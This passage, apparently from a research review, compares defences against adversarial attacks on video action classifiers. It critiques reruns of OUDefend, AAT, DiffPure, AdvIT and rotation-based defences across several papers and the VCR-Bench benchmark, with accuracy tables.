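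The table gives percentages for both classifiers and all five attack settings. AdvIT only detects attacks, so its figures are the share of attacked videos it flagged. The other figures are the share that the classifier labelled correctly. The averages cover all 20 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset.

| Defence | UCF-101, range | HMDB-51, range | Average | C3D clean, UCF-101 | I3D clean, UCF-101 |
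|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.3 | 87.6 |
| AdvIT (detection) | 11.9–31.2 | 9.2–25.0 | 15.9 | – | – |
| OUDefend | 24.3–57.1 | 13.6–32.4 | 32.0 | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| Plain adversarial training | 47.3–64.9 | 38.2–61.9 | 55.6 | 76.2 | 87.3 |
| Cropping and rotating | 0.0–50.0 | 0.0–26.2 | 15.6 | 49.7 | 58.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | 9.0–25.2 | 6.3–32.1 | 18.0 | 65.6 | 53.8 |
| ComDefend | 18.3–85.1 | 18.8–63.5 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
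| DiffPure | 53.6–71.3 | 53.8–67.8 | 62.7 | 71.5 | 82.9 |

AdvIT did far worse here than in its own paper, where its AUC was 97% or more in the main tests. It caught an average of 19% of the attacks on C3D and wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean UCF-101 videos. A strict threshold can't explain a gap that large. If the scores of clean and attacked videos follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 97% would catch about 79% of attacks at that false alarm rate, and AdvIT's results correspond to an AUC of about 76%.

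Song and colleagues attribute the failure to the frame-to-frame consistency of attacks such as StyleFool and U3D, but their results don't fit this explanation very well. On C3D, untargeted StyleFool was the easiest of the five attacks to detect on both datasets. Untargeted Geo-Trap, which they don't describe as consistent, was hardly easier to detect than U3D, at about 15% compared with 12%.

The way they ran AdvIT may be part of the problem. They write that its detection rates don't depend on the video classifier, and report the same false alarm rates for C3D and I3D. But AdvIT compares a model's output on the real frame with its output on the predicted frame, so the choice of model should matter. If they used some other network for the comparison, an attack on C3D might not have fooled that network, and its two outputs would then agree.

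The cropping and rotating result also looks like it came from a faulty rerun. In five of the 20 tests this defence corrected no videos, although the classifiers labelled 38% to 58% of clean videos correctly with the same transformations. Song and colleagues mention that the public code was outdated.

The paper's claim of an improvement of up to 866.2% over existing defences also comes from this row. Song and colleagues averaged the relative improvements across five tests of I3D on UCF-101. In one of those tests, cropping and rotating had corrected only 2.8% of the videos, so the relative improvement there was very large. Averaging the scores before comparing them gives an improvement of about 271%.

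### Why OUDefend lost so much clean accuracy

OUDefend lowered C3D's clean accuracy on UCF-101 by 18.6 points and I3D's by 32.3. Lo and colleagues' own paper reports a one-point gain, which doesn't contradict this because the gain comes from training on clean videos rather than attacked ones.

Adversarial training alone doesn't explain the loss, because in the same test it lowered C3D's score by only 2.1 points and I3D's by 0.3. Either the OUDefend block causes the loss or the networks were trained differently.

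The VFAT-WS paper helps to separate these explanations because Wang and colleagues trained both methods against PGD. On UCF-101, OUDefend's clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of plain adversarial training on all three networks. The block therefore seems fairly harmless, and a difference in training is the likelier cause.

Song and colleagues don't give the attack budget they used to train either network. Plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only slightly, which suggests a weak attack, since PGD training lowered it by 9 to 20 points on UCF-101 in the VFAT-WS paper. They describe OUDefend as a method that needs no retraining. If they added the block to an already trained classifier, the later layers would have received features they weren't trained on. They also had to find a new position for the block, because C3D lacks the residual stages of the network OUDefend was designed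 for.

OUDefend's loss of accuracy on clean videos also lowers its scores under attack. Plain C3D labels 78.3% of clean videos correctly and C3D with OUDefend labels 59.7% correctly, so at most 76% of the videos that plain C3D gets right are still right with OUDefend. If the attacked videos are typical of those plain C3D gets right, C3D with OUDefend would mislabel at least 24% of them without any attack. For I3D the figure is 37%, so its average score of 34% with OUDefend on UCF-101 should be compared with a maximum of about 63%.

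Plain adversarial training beat OUDefend in 19 of the 20 tests. The exception was the U3D attack against the C3D model on UCF-101, where OUDefend scored 57.1% and plain adversarial training scored 47.3%. That test used 602 videos, so the difference is too large to be chance.

### White-box attacks after the same PGD training

The VFAT-WS paper offers a better comparison among the older methods. Wang and colleagues trained every network for 40 epochs at a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255.

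| Dataset and network | Plain adversarial training | OUDefend | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, 3D ResNet-18 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| UCF-101, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 21.7 |
| UCF-101, Video Swin | 22.1 | 20.8 | 20.6 |
| HMDB-51, 3D ResNet-18 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| HMDB-51, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.4 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| HMDB-51, Video Swin | 11.0 | 12.5 | 10.5 |

OUDefend is ahead of plain adversarial training in four rows and behind in two, with an average lead of 0.04 points. AAT is ahead in three rows, and its average lead over all six is 0.8 points. Almost all of AAT's lead comes from one network, the 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 on UCF-101.

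The HMDB-51 results are weak evidence because some of these networks score higher under PGD than on clean videos. On UCF-101 alone, OUDefend's average lead is 0.6 points and AAT's is 1.7.

Wang and colleagues also tested these PGD-trained networks on nine other attacks, a kind of test the OUDefend paper doesn't include. The OUDefend block doesn't seem to help against attacks the networks weren't trained on. Averaged over the nine attacks and six combinations of network and dataset, OUDefend and plain adversarial training differ by less than a tenth of a point.

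Adversarial framing accounted for most of OUDefend's lead in its own paper. In this test, OUDefend did worse than plain adversarial training against framing in four of six cases, and 2 points worse on average. The results ranged from 9 points behind to almost 12 ahead. The earlier framing result may hold only when the network has trained on attacked borders, if it holds at all.

Some of these attacks failed to lower the defended models' scores. With Video Swin on UCF-101, OUDefend scored 51.5% under rectangular occlusion but 39.1% on clean videos. With the same network, plain adversarial training and AAT also scored higher under the border attack than on clean videos.

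The AAT rows may not measure the full version of Kinfu and Vidal's algorithm. Its probability updates should increase training time by more than 50%. In Wang and colleagues' timings, however, AAT took only 27% longer than plain adversarial training on the 3D ResNet-18 (130 minutes against 102) and 10% longer on Video Swin. Wang and colleagues may have used a lighter version that updates the probabilities from a sample of videos.

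### Attacks on mixture-of-experts models

The older methods did worse in Wang and colleagues' later paper, which applies them to a mixture-of-experts model and again uses white-box attacks. The table gives accuracies (%) on UCF-101 at 8/255.

| Attack | Plain adversarial training | OUDefend | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.23 | 51.67 | 49.67 |
| FGSM | 29.56 | 24.73 | 26.92 |
| TT, run on the model itself | 25.05 | 22.75 | 24.51 |
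| AutoAttack | 21.43 | 18.13 | 22.20 |
| PGD | 19.23 | 15.16 | 23.08 |
| PGD with per-frame steps and Lipschitz term | 18.90 | 8.02 | 13.41 |
| Guided attack on the router | 18.24 | 4.29 | 5.93 |
| Joint attack on router and experts | 6.15 | 2.64 | 0.00 |

OUDefend scores below plain adversarial training under every attack, including at the three larger perturbation budgets in the paper, up to 14/255. AAT has the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under the joint attack, where it classifies no videos correctly.

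The router seems to be AAT's weak point, since attacking it alone cuts accuracy to 5.93%. Kinfu and Vidal designed AAT for an ordinary classifier, so a failure in the router is weak evidence of how AAT performs without one. Wang and colleagues also developed the joint attack alongside their own defence, J-TLAT, and none of the older methods used that attack in training.

AutoAttack should be at least about as strong as PGD, but two rows fail this check. OUDefend scores 18.13% under AutoAttack and 15.16% under PGD. At 14/255 the gap is wider, with 15.60% under AutoAttack and 9.12% under PGD. Plain adversarial training shows the same problem at 8/255. The AutoAttack run was probably too short, or used only some of its component attacks. Even the PGD score overstates OUDefend's robustness, because adding the Lipschitz term and the per-frame steps to the attack almost halves the score within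 the same budget.

Small leads mean little here. The paper's other PGD figure for plain adversarial training, 22.09%, is only 1 point below AAT.

The reruns also show how much computation and time OUDefend adds. The block adds few parameters, but it raised the mixture model's computation per clip from 1.83 to 19.94 billion operations, almost eleven times as much. In Song and colleagues' timings, the classifiers took 1.8 to 2.9 times as long with OUDefend. In the VFAT-WS paper, it more than doubled the training time of both 3D ResNets.

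### The same defence in two papers

The VFAT-WS paper and the later mixture-of-experts paper share a first author, so their results are not fully independent, but they still differ on plain adversarial training. At 10/255 on UCF-101, the 3D ResNet-18 in the VFAT-WS paper scores 39.8% under PGD and 30.4% under AutoAttack. The dense 3D ResNet in the mixture-of-experts paper scores 22.0% and 20.1%, even though it is 12 points more accurate on clean videos.

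Differences between the networks and their training may explain some of this. But in the VFAT-WS paper, PGD lowers accuracy by less than 3 points from 42.5% on clean videos, which suggests the attack was weak. The 18-point difference between the two papers under PGD is larger than any PGD or AutoAttack gap between the three older methods within either paper. Ranking one method's score from the first paper against another's from the second would therefore be meaningless.

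### VCR-Bench

VCR-Bench is meant to solve this problem by running 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences in one program, with fixed rules for loading videos, choosing frames and combining predictions. Plinskiy and colleagues tested on 100 random Kinetics-400 videos with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps for iterative white-box attacks. The defences do not include OUDefend, AAT or plain adversarial training.

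The table gives robust accuracy (%) for the six defences with published scores, combined over the classifiers. AMI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM. StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks are named after their designers. One Zhang attack uses DISTS to measure visible change, and the other uses LPIPS.

| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | AMI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | Zhang, DISTS | Zhang, LPIPS |
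|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 3.8 |
| Frame shuffling | 5.3 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 24.9 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 3.6 |
| Temporal median | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 61.8 | 60.5 | 2.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 61.8 | 61.1 | 4.4 |
| Flip | 5.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 4.1 |
| Crop and resize | 9.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 56.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
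| Rotation | 14.0 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 8.0 |

Neither of the two temporal defences helps much. Shuffling adds 0.1 points under I-FGSM and about 1 point under its two momentum variants. The temporal median, which smooths each pixel over neighbouring frames, does worse than no defence under all seven attacks.

Plinskiy and colleagues say they attack the defended classifier whenever the defence is differentiable or they can approximate it, but they don't mark which rows of the table report such attacks. Their score for shuffling suggests that the attacker knew about the defence, because Hwang and colleagues' classifiers were far more accurate with shuffling when the I-FGSM attack didn't account for it. However, that attack had half the budget.

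Rotation gives the best results against five of the seven attacks, but accuracy under I-FGSM is only 14.0%. Rotation also appears to lower clean accuracy from about 74% to 69%, based on the accuracies and attack success rates together. This is why the model is less accurate with rotation than with no defence under StAdv and the DISTS attack, which are both weak. Cropping and resizing barely lowers clean accuracy and does best against those two attacks.

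Part of rotation's gain may disappear under a better attack. The attacks can stop before using all 20 steps, and many did in the undefended tests. If the angle is random and an attack stops at the first wrong label, a new angle in the final test could easily restore the correct label. An attack that used all its steps and averaged its gradients over many angles would show whether the gain shrinks.

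The choice of classifier matters more than any of these defences. Rotation raises accuracy by an average of 12.5 points over the seven attacks. In separate results for individual classifiers, robust accuracy ranges from 10.8% for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, to 40.4% for TAdaFormer. However, the attacks on TAdaFormer used almost all of their 20 steps on average, so longer attacks might reduce its lead.

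Small differences in these tables are uncertain because the tests used only 100 videos. Many classifiers contribute to each score, but they all see the same videos, so the uncertainty remains. VCR-Bench also includes VideoPure, JPEG compression, randomised smoothing and an image purifier called FreqPure, but the paper gives no scores for them.

### The results side by side

The table below lists the main tests by other groups on action classifiers. Percentages in the last column are accuracies unless otherwise noted. Test sets and attack budgets differ, so scores are comparable only between defences that the same group tested against the same attack.

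| Defence | Tester | Attack | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvIT | Song and colleagues | StyleFool, U3D, Geo-Trap; UCF-101 | Black-box, no knowledge of the defence | 11.9–31.2% detected |
| OUDefend | Song and colleagues | Same | Same | 24.3–57.1% |
| Plain adversarial training | Song and colleagues | Same | Same | 47.3–64.9% |
| DiffPure | Song and colleagues | Same | Same | 53.6–71.3% |
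| DiffPure | Tang and colleagues | PGD, 8/255 | The classifier only | 72.5–78.0% |
| DiffPure | Tang and colleagues | DiffHammer, 8/255 | Classifier and defence | 7.5–12.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, 16/255; UCF-101 | Everything | 16.7–24.5% |
| OUDefend | Wang and colleagues | Same | Everything | 18.1–26.2% |
| AAT | Wang and colleagues | Same | Everything | 20.6–26.2% |
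| Plain adversarial training | Wang and colleagues | PGD / joint attack, 8/255; UCF-101 | Everything | 19.2% / 6.2% |
| OUDefend | Wang and colleagues | Same | Everything | 15.2% / 2.6% |
| AAT | Wang and colleagues | Same | Everything | 23.1% / 0.0% |
| Defence patterns | The FeatureFool team | FeatureFool | Black-box, no knowledge of the defence | 32–36% |
| Frame shuffling | Jiang and colleagues | PGD with BPDA, 4/255; UCF-101 | Classifier and defence | 12.9% |
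| Frame shuffling | Plinskiy and colleagues | I-FGSM, 8/255; Kinetics-400 | Probably classifier and defence | 5.3% |
| Rotation | Plinskiy and colleagues | Same | Probably classifier and defence | 14.0% |

None of these tests includes an adaptive attack on defence patterns. Tang and colleagues describe the patterns as fixed masks laid over the video, and if that is right, such an attack would be easy to run.

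### Rankings that repeat and rankings that reverse

The most consistent result is that frame shuffling adds little protection against an iterative attack that accounts for it. Jiang and colleagues, Plinskiy and colleagues, and the group that proposed the defence all found this, using different classifiers and attack budgets.

Other groups also found that DiffPure scores highly against uninformed attackers. It had the best average of the seven older defences in Song and colleagues' tests, and it did well against gray-box PGD in the FMVP paper, although its accuracy collapsed under DiffHammer. The two groups probably used very different settings, though. Song and colleagues took about 0.46 seconds to classify each video with DiffPure, while even the faster version in Tang and colleagues' tests took about eight times as long on the same model of graphics card.

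Other groups' tests did not reproduce OUDefend's lead over plain adversarial training. OUDefend did better on all six attacks in its own paper, but only matched plain adversarial training in the VFAT-WS paper. It did worse under every attack in the mixture-of-experts paper and in all but one of Song and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues' results are the weakest evidence because of the doubts about training, but even without them there is no outside support for a reliable gain. The OUDefend block also makes both training and classification much slower.

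Whether AAT or plain adversarial training does better depends on the attack and the network. Kinfu and Vidal found that AAT had the advantage at large budgets under PGD. The VFAT-WS paper reports the same advantage on one network, and the mixture-of-experts paper reports it under PGD. The advantage disappears or reverses on Video Swin and under attacks aimed at the router.

Cropping and rotating has the lowest average in Song and colleagues' tests but the two best rows in VCR-Bench. The attackers in the first study didn't know about the defence, so it should have done better there. The likely reason it didn't is that study's implementation, which lowered C3D's clean accuracy by almost 29 points, while rotation in VCR-Bench lowered clean accuracy by about 5.

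None of these studies independently tests SECVID, VideoPure, FMVP, VFAT-WS or J-TLAT on action classifiers. Each of these defences ranked first overall in the paper that introduced it. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) found that eleven input defences, including VideoPure, gave video-language models only limited and inconsistent protection against attacks that hide harmful content from the models.
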